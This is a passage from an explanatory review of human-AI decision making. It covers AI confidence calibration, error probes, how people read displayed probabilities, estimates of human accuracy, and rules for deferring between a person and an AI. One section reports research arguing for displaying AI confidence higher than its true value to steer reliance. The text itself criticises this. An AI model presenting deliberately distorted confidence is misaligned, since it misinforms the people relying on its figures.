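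*Semantic entropy* extends the idea of agreement to free-text answers. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the calculation, in which a second model groups answers that imply each other. The entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers about a drug's side effects fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if they all meant the same and 2.30 if they all differed. On the table questions, semantic entropy did about as well as simple agreement.

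Neither agreement nor semantic entropy can detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only confabulations, which are false answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. If a model has learned a wrong dose from its training data, all ten answers may give that dose, and the entropy would then be zero.

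Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error inside the model. They train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues used activations from after the model had read a question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions, and predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a model's code would pass its tests, compared with 0.66 when predicting from the length of the request alone.

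However, a probe can do well merely by recognising hard questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), internal activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points when the predictor already used simple facts about the question, such as its category. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal activations to signals from the model's output raised AUROC by between 0.002 and 0.06. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which most organisations buying a commercial model do not have. For them, combining stated confidence with agreement between two or three answers is probably the best starting point.

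### Unfamiliar cases

Every method that learns from past cases assumes that new ones will resemble them. If a hospital buys a new scanner, a score that used to mean an 85% chance of being right might now mean 60%, but the old correction would still report 85%. Probes are particularly vulnerable. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors built on internal activations performed almost at random outside their training data, even on similarly structured question-answering tasks. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared several such detectors and found that most did no better than chance, though two designs reached an AUROC of about 0.88 on one benchmark.

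Stated confidence can also be badly wrong on new problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. They removed those that had already been solved or had faulty statements, which left 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every conjecture a 50% chance.

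The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the scores to decide which problem to try first, but not to judge whether an attempt was likely to succeed. With only nine successes, the AUROC is imprecise. Selecting problems by their high scores also tends to pick out overestimates, so the overconfidence might be smaller on problems someone else had chosen.

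Models report low confidence on some questions they can't answer. On the unknowable questions in *ConfidenceBench*, they generally gave a confidence of 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, though their accuracy was somewhat higher. The difficulty is less obvious when a conjecture resembles solved ones. Before relying on an AI's confidence in a new setting, a designer needs to check it against fresh cases from that setting with known answers.

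### What people do with the number

A good probability estimate helps only if people use it well. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right half the time. It raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the answer (high confidence in right answers or low confidence in wrong ones), but by only 2 points when the label was misleading. The researchers call the fitting labels "calibrated", but these labels also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers. The two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

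People can learn to correct for a misleading signal if they quickly find out whether the advice was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. The cover task was again to find the most common colour of dot, but the colours were equally common, so looking at the dots did not help. The AI was right half the time, and participants found out whether it was right after each of 50 rounds. Each participant saw one of four relationships between the AI's confidence and its correctness.

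| The AI's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

Participants corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well, but they had much more trouble with the reversed signal. Of the people who saw it, 44% never learned to use it, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

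The researchers modelled a participant's log-odds that the AI is right as b + w × the log-odds of the AI's stated confidence. Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence, and both change after each result. At first, participants treated a stated 50% as about 65%. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.6 to −1.9 while w rose to nearly 3. On those averages, participants learned most but not all of the correction, and ended up believing the AI once its stated confidence passed about 66%, when the best cut-off was 75%.

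These conditions were unusually favourable for learning because participants got immediate feedback and had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. The signal was also nearly perfect, since someone who understood it fully could have been right 97% of the time. Language models often have an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8. At that level, many confident answers would be wrong by chance, and people would need far more cases to see the pattern. Designers should therefore correct the figures rather than leave users to do it.

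### Showing a number that isn't true

Even a calibrated number may not have the intended effect. According to prospect theory, a theory from behavioural economics about how people weigh risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues used its standard formula,

perceived probability = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.71, a value fitted to people in the United States. By this formula, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, and 10% feels like about 17%. Nizri and colleagues reversed the distortion, so that a true chance of 79% would appear on screen as roughly 90%.

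They tested this on 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 people deciding whether to approve loans. Calibration alone hardly changed how closely decisions followed the predictions. Adding the prospect-theory correction made decisions follow the predictions significantly more closely in both tasks, although people's ratings of their trust in the system did not change. The study did not measure whether people made better decisions. Using a single value of γ for everyone will also mislead anyone who takes percentages literally.

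Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue more directly for deliberately distorting the confidence an AI displays in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They trained a model on thousands of interactions to predict how people use advice, then used it to choose what confidence the AI should display. In tests on four tasks with hundreds of participants, showing the AI as more confident than it was could improve people's final answers. This is plausible, given how often people reject correct advice. If people discount the confidence they see, exaggerating it can bring their reliance to about the right level.

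The obvious objection is that the display misinforms people. Fregosi and colleagues warn that such distortion could reduce transparency and encourage over-reliance, especially where a person remains accountable for the decision. In their experiment, people often accepted wrong advice when it came with high confidence. People may also use the number for other decisions. For example, a doctor who sees 95% might skip a further test that a true figure of 80% would have justified.

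Distorting the AI's stated confidence may not work for long, either. People in the 50-round experiment learned to discount an overconfident AI, and users who regularly find out the right answer would probably learn to discount deliberately exaggerated confidence too. The designer would then have to exaggerate more, and people who discovered the exaggeration would have good reason to distrust every figure. Some researchers instead adjust the AI's confidence to fit the person's own, which requires estimating the person's confidence as well. It is safer to keep the figure accurate and look for better ways to present it.

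Higher confidence does not always make an AI more persuasive. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. A simulated AI gave a verdict on a scale from confident that the account was a lie to confident that it was true, and participants answered on the same scale. The more confidently the AI called an account a lie, the further participants moved away from its verdict.

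Part of that pattern may come from how the researchers measured distance. Someone who rates most accounts as probably true will be further from a confident accusation than from a hesitant one, even if they ignore the AI. But people were also less accurate than the AI alone, and that result does not depend on the distance measure. With help from an AI that was right 89% of the time, people separated lies from truths with an AUROC of 0.76, while the AI alone reached 0.90.

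Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse someone falsely. Participants also overrated their own ability to detect lies. Unaided people do this about as accurately as chance, yet the judgments of participants who thought they were better at it than the AI tended to differ more from the AI's.

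## Estimating how likely the person is to be right

A designer can correct an AI's scores against thousands of past results, but a person may have answered only a few recorded cases, or none. The comparison rule still requires an estimate of how likely the person is to be right, so the designer has to make one from whatever evidence is available.

| Evidence | What it needs | What it offers for a new user |
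|---|---|---|
| Stated self-confidence | A question before each piece of advice | An immediate estimate, often a poor one |
| Past accuracy | The person's earlier answers, marked right or wrong | Only the average of other users |
| Accuracy on similar cases | Many marked answers, or a model of how the person decides | Little until they have answered about 20 cases |
| Other people's accuracy on the same case | Several people's answers to that case, marked | An estimate for a typical person |
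| A model of skill and difficulty | Many people's marked answers to overlapping sets of cases | An estimate for a typical person, which improves with each answer |

### Asking the person

The easiest method is to ask people how sure they are. Their answers can draw on things that no record contains, such as a doctor's memory of an almost identical rash. But stated confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy, as the visual-puzzle study showed. Before building their 2023 estimation method, Ma and colleagues ran a small study and found no statistical relationship between the two.

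People can learn to judge themselves better. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested three methods on the income task, without any AI advice:

- *Thinking the opposite.* Before rating their confidence, participants named features of the profile that pointed to the other answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- *Betting.* Participants could stake up to 10 coins on each answer, from a fund of 200 coins worth $1.
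- *Feedback.* Participants first practised on 20 extra cases. After each one they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. They also saw a reliability diagram of their own answers.

Among 241 participants, thinking the opposite and feedback both reduced calibration error compared with a control group, but betting did not. Thinking the opposite was the most mentally demanding, so it suits serious decisions better than quick ones. Feedback takes extra time and requires cases with known answers. The control group had the worst-calibrated confidence, but they rated their confidence as more accurate than the thinking and feedback groups did.

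The researchers then gave 117 people advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who had received the feedback training more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They made fewer mistakes than untrained participants when the advice was right, and about as many when it was wrong. Their final answers were more accurate than those of the untrained group or the AI alone.

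Better-calibrated confidence may not have caused much of this improvement. The trained group had practised on 20 more cases and been shown the right answers, and already scored 78% before seeing any advice. Training made no significant difference to accuracy on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, which are the cases where knowing whom to trust matters. The trained group also did worse than the untrained group when the AI's confidence was misleading, because following whoever is more confident then often leads to the wrong answer.

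People's confidence can also change when an AI displays its own. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict incomes in three rounds of 40 profiles, with an AI in the second round only. The AI was 80% accurate and showed an average confidence of 80.4%. People's average confidence moved towards the AI's in the second round, and was still closer to it in the third, without the AI. Their accuracy stayed at about 64%. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it made their calibration worse.

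Asking for people's confidence before showing them the AI's did not prevent the drift. Participants always answered first, but they had already seen the AI's confidence on earlier cases. Telling them immediately whether each answer was right weakened the drift. Before the AI appeared, people with higher average confidence were slightly more accurate (r = 0.17), but this relationship then disappeared (r = 0.06 and 0.03). Even the initial correlation was of little use for estimating ability, since it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy between people.

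The same tendency might benefit people if the AI displays modest confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were of a type that can indicate cancer. They practised with the right answers, then with predictions from an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally worked alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts.

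Only the group with the over-cautious AI became better calibrated. When these participants judged something 90% likely, it was true about 65% of the time at the start and 77% at the end, according to the paper's fitted curve and ignoring a small general bias. Much of the gain seems to have come from giving less extreme answers in general. They improved no more than the other groups at telling the two types of cell apart, so they probably learned little about which of their own answers to doubt.

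A designer could also leave people's confidence alone and correct the confidence ratings they give, using the methods that correct an AI's scores. Estimating one person's miscalibration often requires 100 answers or more. A single correction for all users needs far fewer answers from each, but it adjusts underconfident and overconfident people in the same way.

### Counting past answers

A person's track record does not depend on how well they know themselves, but a short one is unreliable. Someone who got 14 of 20 cases right has an estimated accuracy of 70%, though the true figure could plausibly be 48–85%. With 70 right out of 100, the range narrows to 60–78%.

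For a new user, it makes sense to start from the average of earlier users and let the person's own results gradually replace it. Suppose the average is 65%, and the designer gives it the same weight as 20 answers. A newcomer who gets four of the first five cases right has a raw score of 80%, but the estimate is

(4 + 0.65 × 20) ÷ (5 + 20) = 68%

If the newcomer keeps up that rate for 100 cases, the estimate rises to (80 + 13) ÷ 120, or about 78%. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. A weight of 20 answers suits a task where people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The average should get more weight when people differ less.

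On some tasks, people differ very little in accuracy. The accuracy of Li and colleagues' participants over 120 income profiles had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and luck alone could produce up to about 4.4, so the real differences between people were probably only 3 or 4 points. On such a task, a new user's lack of a personal record hardly matters, and the designer gains more from finding out which cases people get wrong.

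### Predicting answers to similar cases

An overall record gives the same figure for every case, even though people are better at some kinds of case than at others. Counting only similar past cases would reveal the difference, but someone's first 20 answers may include just one or two that resemble the case at hand. Ma and colleagues' 2023 method gets around the shortage by predicting what the person would have answered on cases they have never seen. On the income task, it had these steps:

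1. The person judges 20 profiles without AI help.
2. A program fits a decision tree to the answers. This is a series of simple tests, such as whether someone has more than 13 years of education, that reproduces the person's choices.
3. The program turns the tree into if-then rules, and the person edits any that don't match how they decide.
4. For a new case, the program finds the ten most similar profiles in a store of about 34,000 with known incomes. It applies the person's rules to each one and checks whether the resulting answer is right.
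5. It combines the ten results into a score, giving closer profiles more weight.

The program uses the person's 20 answers only to learn how the person decides, so nobody has to mark them. It then checks that way of deciding against the known incomes of the stored profiles.

The researchers chose rules after trying out two editing screens with ten people each. Seven of the ten who directly edited the tree said it could not represent how they decided. One said he sometimes started from age and sometimes from education, whereas a tree always starts from the same test. If the edited rules don't cover a case, the program uses the original tree.

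The score in the last step is

correctness likelihood = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [wᵢ × cᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × 0.5], with wᵢ = α ÷ (α + dᵢ)

Here N is the number of neighbours, and cᵢ is 1 if the rules give the right answer for neighbour i and 0 otherwise. The distance dᵢ is how much the neighbour's features differ from the new case's. An identical neighbour has a weight wᵢ of 1 and counts fully. As the distance grows, the weight falls and the neighbour's contribution moves towards 0.5, the value of a guess. The constant α is the distance at which the weight is one half. Ma and colleagues set it to 2, based on the median distance between stored profiles.

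With four neighbours instead of ten, the calculation might look like this:

| Distance | Weight | Answer from the rules | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Right | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | Wrong | 0 + 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Right | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.25 | Right | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.63 |

The contributions add up to about 2.54, and dividing by four gives a correctness likelihood of about 0.64. A plain count would give 0.75, because three of the four answers are right. The weighted score is lower because the wrong answer is on a close neighbour and one of the right ones is on a distant neighbour.

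Thirty people tested the method by building their rules from 20 cases and then answering another 20 without AI help. The original trees predicted 77.5% of these later answers and the edited rules predicted 80.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, so a designer short of time could probably skip the editing.

People with higher average scores were also more accurate (r = 0.48), though with only 30 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.72. This correlation compares people with one another, while the comparison rule depends on whether the person or the AI is better on each case. The researchers tested these case-by-case judgements on the complementary cases. Their method picked the right party in 76.4% of them, compared with 66.7% for a threshold rule that favoured the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%.

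The improvement is statistically significant but small in practice. People and the AI were each right about 70% of the time, so if their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right in about 8 of the 20 cases. An improvement of ten percentage points on those 8 cases is less than one case per person. Even so, using the estimates in the advice screen improved decisions in a larger experiment.

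The score also tends to underrate skilled people. If the rules mispredict about one answer in five at random, someone who is right on 90% of similar cases will appear to be right on about 75%. The weighting lowers the score further. Ten right answers at a distance of 2 give a score of 0.75, so the comparison rule would pick an AI with 80% confidence even over a person who never makes a mistake on such cases. Before comparing the two figures, a designer should check how often people with a given score are right and correct the score to match.

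The income task suits this method unusually well. Each profile had only five features (age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly hours), which made it easy to write rules and measure distances. X-rays and legal documents would need a different way to do both. Some people decide by intuition and can't state rules. Nobody has shown that the method works for experts. The model also doesn't update, so its estimates would still rest on people's first 20 answers even after they had improved.

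### Separating skill from difficulty

A person's record also depends on which cases they happened to get. A specialist who sees only the hardest referrals may have a worse record than a junior colleague. Test designers deal with this through *item response theory*, which estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from a table of who answered what correctly. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

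probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability is one point higher than difficulty, the probability is 73%, and if it is one point lower, 27%. A fuller version has three parameters for each question:

probability of a right answer = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

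The number a determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Test designers call it the question's discrimination, which is different from the discrimination of a confidence signal. The number c is the chance of guessing correctly. On a yes-or-no question with c at 0.5 and a at 1, someone whose ability is one point below the difficulty has a 63% chance of being right. This version never gives a probability below 50% on such a question, so it does not fit cases that mislead most people, which the Rasch model allows for.

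Earlier users' answers can be used to estimate the questions' parameters. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains that once these are known, standard methods can estimate a person's ability from their results. But the estimate is imprecise when the person has given only a few answers. Under the Rasch model, its standard error is at best 2 ÷ √n after n answers. After three answers, someone with a 50% chance of getting a question right could easily appear to have a 24% or 76% chance. After 20, the corresponding range is 39% to 61%.

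In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) combined item response theory with partial pooling to study 667 people and 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They had only about three unaided answers per person, which they caution was enough to estimate how ability varied across the group but not to rank individuals.

Their results support a simple model. The researchers found no sign that question difficulty changed the benefit of AI help differently for different people, and letting the steepness a differ between questions did not reliably improve predictions. But each person answered questions from only one subject, so the researchers could not tell whether someone was good at physics but poor at mathematics. A designer who expects such differences would need a separate ability estimate for each kind of case.

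Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who do best alone are not always those who do best with an AI. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.64 at most. The comparison rule uses the person's chance of being right without the AI, so decisions made with advice are the wrong evidence for estimating it. Once a system is in use, nearly every recorded decision may have been made with advice. Collecting an initial answer before showing the advice, at least on a sample of cases, keeps the estimate of unaided ability up to date.

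### People and cases without a history

Research on *learning to defer* has addressed the new-user problem more directly. These systems decide some cases themselves and hand others to a person, so they have to predict which cases that person will judge better. Older systems needed retraining for each new expert. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) instead describe a new expert by a small set of past decisions. One version of their system finds the decisions most relevant to the current case, much as Ma and colleagues' method finds similar profiles, but it learns from data what counts as relevant. It can handle images, and the researchers tested it on tasks including skin-lesion diagnosis.

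In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) reduced the data needed to train such a system. In their most demanding test, the system learned from only 20 of each expert's answers, two for each of ten types of image, and then predicted whether the expert would be right on other images. However, the experts were simulated. Each was always right on eight types and always wrong on the other two, so two examples of each type would reveal the whole pattern. Real people make some mistakes on nearly every type of case, so 20 answers would show their weaknesses much less clearly.

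If many people have already answered the same question, their success rate is a good starting estimate of how likely anyone else is to be right. This works for exam questions and standard training cases, but there are no earlier answers for a new patient. The designer can instead ask several colleagues for their answers and see whether they agree, on the assumption that people agree more often when they are right.

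In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people checked facts and judged whether AI systems had behaved deceptively or unsafely. Three people answered each of 3,957 items, and the most common answer was right 62.5% of the time. How strongly the three agreed only weakly predicted whether they were right, with an AUROC of 0.64. The confidence of the two AI models was somewhat more informative, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.68.

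Signals this weak made it hard to choose between the people's answers and the AI's. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, from 65.3% for one of the models alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence signals and corrections. Even the best selection rule for each combination was, on average, 0.3 percentage points less accurate than simply using whichever of the people or the AI was more accurate alone.

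A language model could estimate difficulty without consulting anyone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to rate exam questions whose difficulty for real students was known. The average rank correlation between the ratings and actual difficulty was 0.28, and 0.13 for medical licensing questions. Stronger models were not reliably better. GPT-5 scored 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44. The models tended to underestimate difficulty. Asking them to imagine weak, average and strong students and then averaging the ratings raised the mean correlation to 0.35.

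Simulating a whole class has produced much better results. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models play school pupils of varying ability, then fitted item response models to their answers. The resulting estimates of question difficulty correlated with real pupils' success rates at up to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in three American school grades. Language models that were weaker at mathematics made better predictions. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that strong models struggle to make a weak student's mistakes even when told to.

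The two studies used different tests and models, so their correlations are not directly comparable. School mathematics may be an easy case, since even in Li and colleagues' study the models did best on mathematics questions. *SMART* (2025) trains the simulated students instead of only prompting them. It rewards answers that are likely under an item response model for a student of the given ability, and it predicted difficulty better than earlier methods even with few training questions.

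These methods estimate how hard a question is for people in general. To get one person's chance of being right, a designer would still have to combine the predicted difficulty with an estimate of that person's ability. Predictions that correlate highly with actual difficulty can still make every question look too easy, and the person's estimated chance of being right would then be too high. A clinic could correct this error by having its own doctors answer a few dozen cases with known diagnoses, which would also provide the first estimates of their ability.

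## Turning the two estimates into a rule for whom to rely on

Once a designer has estimated how likely the person and the AI each are to be right on a case, a rule can use the two estimates to choose which one to rely on. Software can show that choice to the person as a recommendation, or it can decide some cases itself and send the rest to a person. Either way, the rule has to work with estimates that are partly wrong.

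### Three rules

The threshold rule uses only the AI's estimate, while the comparison rule selects the party with the higher estimate. A *two-threshold rule* uses both estimates without comparing them. It selects the person only if their estimate is above one value and the AI's is below another. Otherwise, it selects the AI.

The table applies the rules to four cases, with the threshold rule set at 0.70. The two-threshold rule is to rely on the person if their estimate is above 0.60 and the AI's is below 0.70.

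| AI's estimate | Person's estimate | Threshold | Two-threshold | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.55 | Person | AI | AI |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | Person | Person | AI |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | Person | Person | Person |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | AI | AI | Person |

If both estimates were correct, the comparison rule would give at least as many right answers as any other way of choosing between the person and the AI. The threshold rule remains popular because it doesn't need an estimate of the person's ability for each case. A designer can try each threshold on past cases and keep the one that would have produced the most right answers. The two-threshold rule hands fewer cases to the person than a single-threshold rule with the same AI threshold, which suits tasks where the AI is usually better. It needs more past cases because it has two thresholds to fit.

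### What errors in the estimates cost

Suppose the AI has a 0.70 chance of being right and the designer knows this exactly. The person's true chance is 0.60, but the designer's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, about what you would get from estimating it from ten marked answers. The comparison rule should choose the AI, but it will choose the person whenever the estimate is more than 0.10 too high, which happens about a quarter of the time. Each mistake lowers the chance of a right answer by 0.10, so the average chance of a right answer under the rule is 0.675 instead of 0.70.

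When the gap between the parties is wider, each mistake causes a larger loss, but mistakes happen less often. The average loss is the gap multiplied by Φ(−gap ÷ σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This average loss never exceeds about 0.17 × σ, or 0.026 here.

A loss of 0.025 per case can cancel the gain from choosing between the person and the AI, because that gain is often small. Suppose the AI has a 0.70 chance of being right on every case, while the person has a 0.80 chance on some cases and 0.60 on the rest. If the person is better on half the cases, always choosing correctly between them would give 75% accuracy, and the rule with noisy estimates gives 72.5%. If the person is better on only a quarter, perfect choices would give 72.5%, but the noisy rule gives 70%, the same as always following the AI. If the person is better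 on fewer than a quarter, the noisy rule does worse than the AI alone.

A designer can reduce the damage by having the rule choose the weaker party only when its estimated chance of being right is higher by a set margin. In the example where the person is better on a quarter of cases, the rule could require the person's estimate to be at least 12 points above the AI's. Accuracy would then be about 70.6%, a small gain compared with none without the margin. Partial pooling, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, has much the same effect.

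### The likelier party and the best action

Relying on whoever is more likely to be right does not always lead to the best decision. Suppose a doctor says a mole is benign and has a 0.8 chance of being right, while an AI says it is malignant and has a 0.6 chance. Under this rule, we follow the doctor and the patient goes home.

Suppose that malignant and benign moles are equally common, that the doctor and the AI make independent errors, and that each is equally accurate on both kinds of mole. The AI's answer multiplies the odds of malignancy by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and the doctor's answer multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The odds of malignancy are therefore 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 to 1, a probability of 0.27.

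If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, sending 100 such patients home would cause 27 × 10 = 270 units of harm, while biopsying all of them would cause 73. A biopsy is the better choice whenever the probability of malignancy is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

At these costs, the doctor should order a biopsy even without the AI, because being 80% sure that a mole is benign leaves a 20% chance of cancer. The AI can change the decision when the doctor is surer. A doctor who is 92% sure would send the patient home, but the AI's disagreement raises the chance of cancer from 8% to 11.5%, which justifies a biopsy even though the AI is much less likely than the doctor to be right. The result also depends on how common the disease is. If only one mole in ten were malignant beforehand, the probability in the first example would be 4% instead of 27%.

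This method, called *Bayesian combination*, treats both answers as evidence about the truth, discarding neither. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues developed a version for people and AI in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper for the finding that a combined system can outperform both the person and the AI when their errors are not closely correlated.

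On a yes-or-no question where both kinds of error are equally serious and both outcomes equally common, Bayesian combination always gives the same answer as the comparison rule. With more than two possible answers, the most probable answer after combination can be one that neither the person nor the AI ranked first. Suppose a doctor gives eczema 50%, psoriasis 45% and a fungal infection 5%, while an AI gives them 5%, 45% and 50%. If the three conditions were equally common beforehand and the two judgements are independent, multiplying the two probabilities for each condition and rescaling the results to total 100% gives psoriasis about 80%.

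The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the two parties' errors are independent. If two parties who are each 80% likely to be right agree, it gives their answer a 94% chance of being right. But if they always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no information and the chance is still 80%. For this reason, an AI is often better paired with a person than with a second AI. In a study of oversight tasks, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and those of an AI model, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies.

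### When higher confidence means a lower chance

Bayesian combination also assumes that an outcome becomes more likely when either party is more confident in it. That can be false even if both parties are calibrated. Suppose 100 patients fall into four equal groups, according to what a doctor and an AI each say about their chance of having a disease. The table shows how many in each group have the disease.

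| | AI says 40% | AI says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor says 45% | 10% | 80% |
| Doctor says 55% | 70% | 40% |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Among patients the AI gives a 60% chance of having the disease, for example, 80% of one half and 40% of the other have it, which averages 60%. But among patients the doctor puts at 55%, those with the higher AI estimate are less likely to be ill. This could happen if some harmless feature, such as an old scar, leads both the doctor and the AI to raise their estimates.

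The best policy is to treat only the two groups on which the doctor and the AI lean in opposite directions, which gives the right decision for 75% of patients. Doctors who assume that a higher AI figure means a higher risk would never find this policy. Their best option would be to treat everyone except the patients both rate low, which gives the right decision for 70%.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez proved the general result in *Human-aligned calibration for AI-assisted decision making* (2023). Even if an AI displays calibrated confidence, a rational person who puts more trust in more confident predictions may never reach the best decisions. Their remedy is *human alignment*, which means that the chance of the outcome never falls when the AI's confidence, the person's confidence or both rise. Software can move an AI towards alignment by recalibrating its figures separately for each level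 of the person's confidence. In the example, when the doctor says 55%, the software would display 70% instead of the AI's 40%, and 40% instead of the AI's 60%. The doctor would have to state a confidence level first, and the designer would need enough past cases at each level.

The same two researchers tested the idea on 703 people in a 2025 follow-up, *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*. Participants predicted the outcome of a card game and gave their confidence before and after seeing the AI's. Three groups had the same AI but saw different mixes of cards, which changed how well its confidence was aligned with theirs. A fourth group saw the same mix as one of these groups, but the researchers had corrected the AI's confidence to improve alignment. Groups with closer alignment made better decisions, though the different mixes of cards may explain part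 of the difference.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) ask in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* whether alignment also makes it easier to learn from experience. They prove that under perfect alignment, the best policy is to apply a threshold to the AI's confidence, where the threshold depends on the person's confidence and on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the biopsy example above, the threshold is the point where the probability that the mole is benign falls below 10 ÷ 11.

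Alignment leaves much less to learn. The card game had four levels of human confidence and, in three of the groups, 13 levels of AI confidence, so a learner who can't assume alignment has to find out what to do for each of the 52 combinations. Assuming alignment reduces this to four thresholds. The researchers ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and from four tasks in an earlier study with 471 participants. In every task except predicting incomes from census data, the algorithms that assumed alignment made fewer serious mistakes while learning than one that did not, even though alignment was imperfect. Because the learners were algorithms, the test does not show that people would learn faster too.

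### Learning the rule from past cases

The rules so far take the AI as it is. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, can instead train the AI together with the rule for handing over cases. It needs three things for each past case: the information about it (x), the correct answer (y) and the person's answer (m). The aim is to make the whole system wrong as seldom as possible:

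system error = average of [(1 − r) × (1 if h ≠ y) + r × (1 if m ≠ y)]

Here h is the AI's answer, and r is 1 if the system hands the case to the person and 0 if the AI decides. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the ideal solution is the comparison rule. For each x, the system should hand over the case if the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer.

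A simpler method is to train an accurate AI, estimate each party's chance of being right separately, and compare the estimates, but Mozannar and Sontag show why this can fail. Suppose an AI can only learn simple patterns, and an expert is excellent on one large group of cases and poor on a smaller one. If the AI is trained for overall accuracy, it will be fitted to both groups and may do badly on each. Training it together with the handover rule can leave the large group to the expert, so that the AI is fitted mainly to the small one.

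No efficient method can minimise the system error directly, so Mozannar and Sontag use a substitute. They give the AI one extra output, "defer", alongside its possible answers, and minimise

loss = −log q(y) − (1 if m = y) × log q(defer)

where q is the share of the total that the AI assigns to each output. When the person was wrong, the AI can reduce its loss only by assigning more to the right answer. When the person was right, assigning more to "defer" helps as well. If the AI's best answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and the person has 0.8, the ideal outputs are 0.7 ÷ 1.8 = 0.39 for that answer and 0.8 ÷ 1.8 = 0.44 for "defer". "Defer" is higher, so the system hands over the case.

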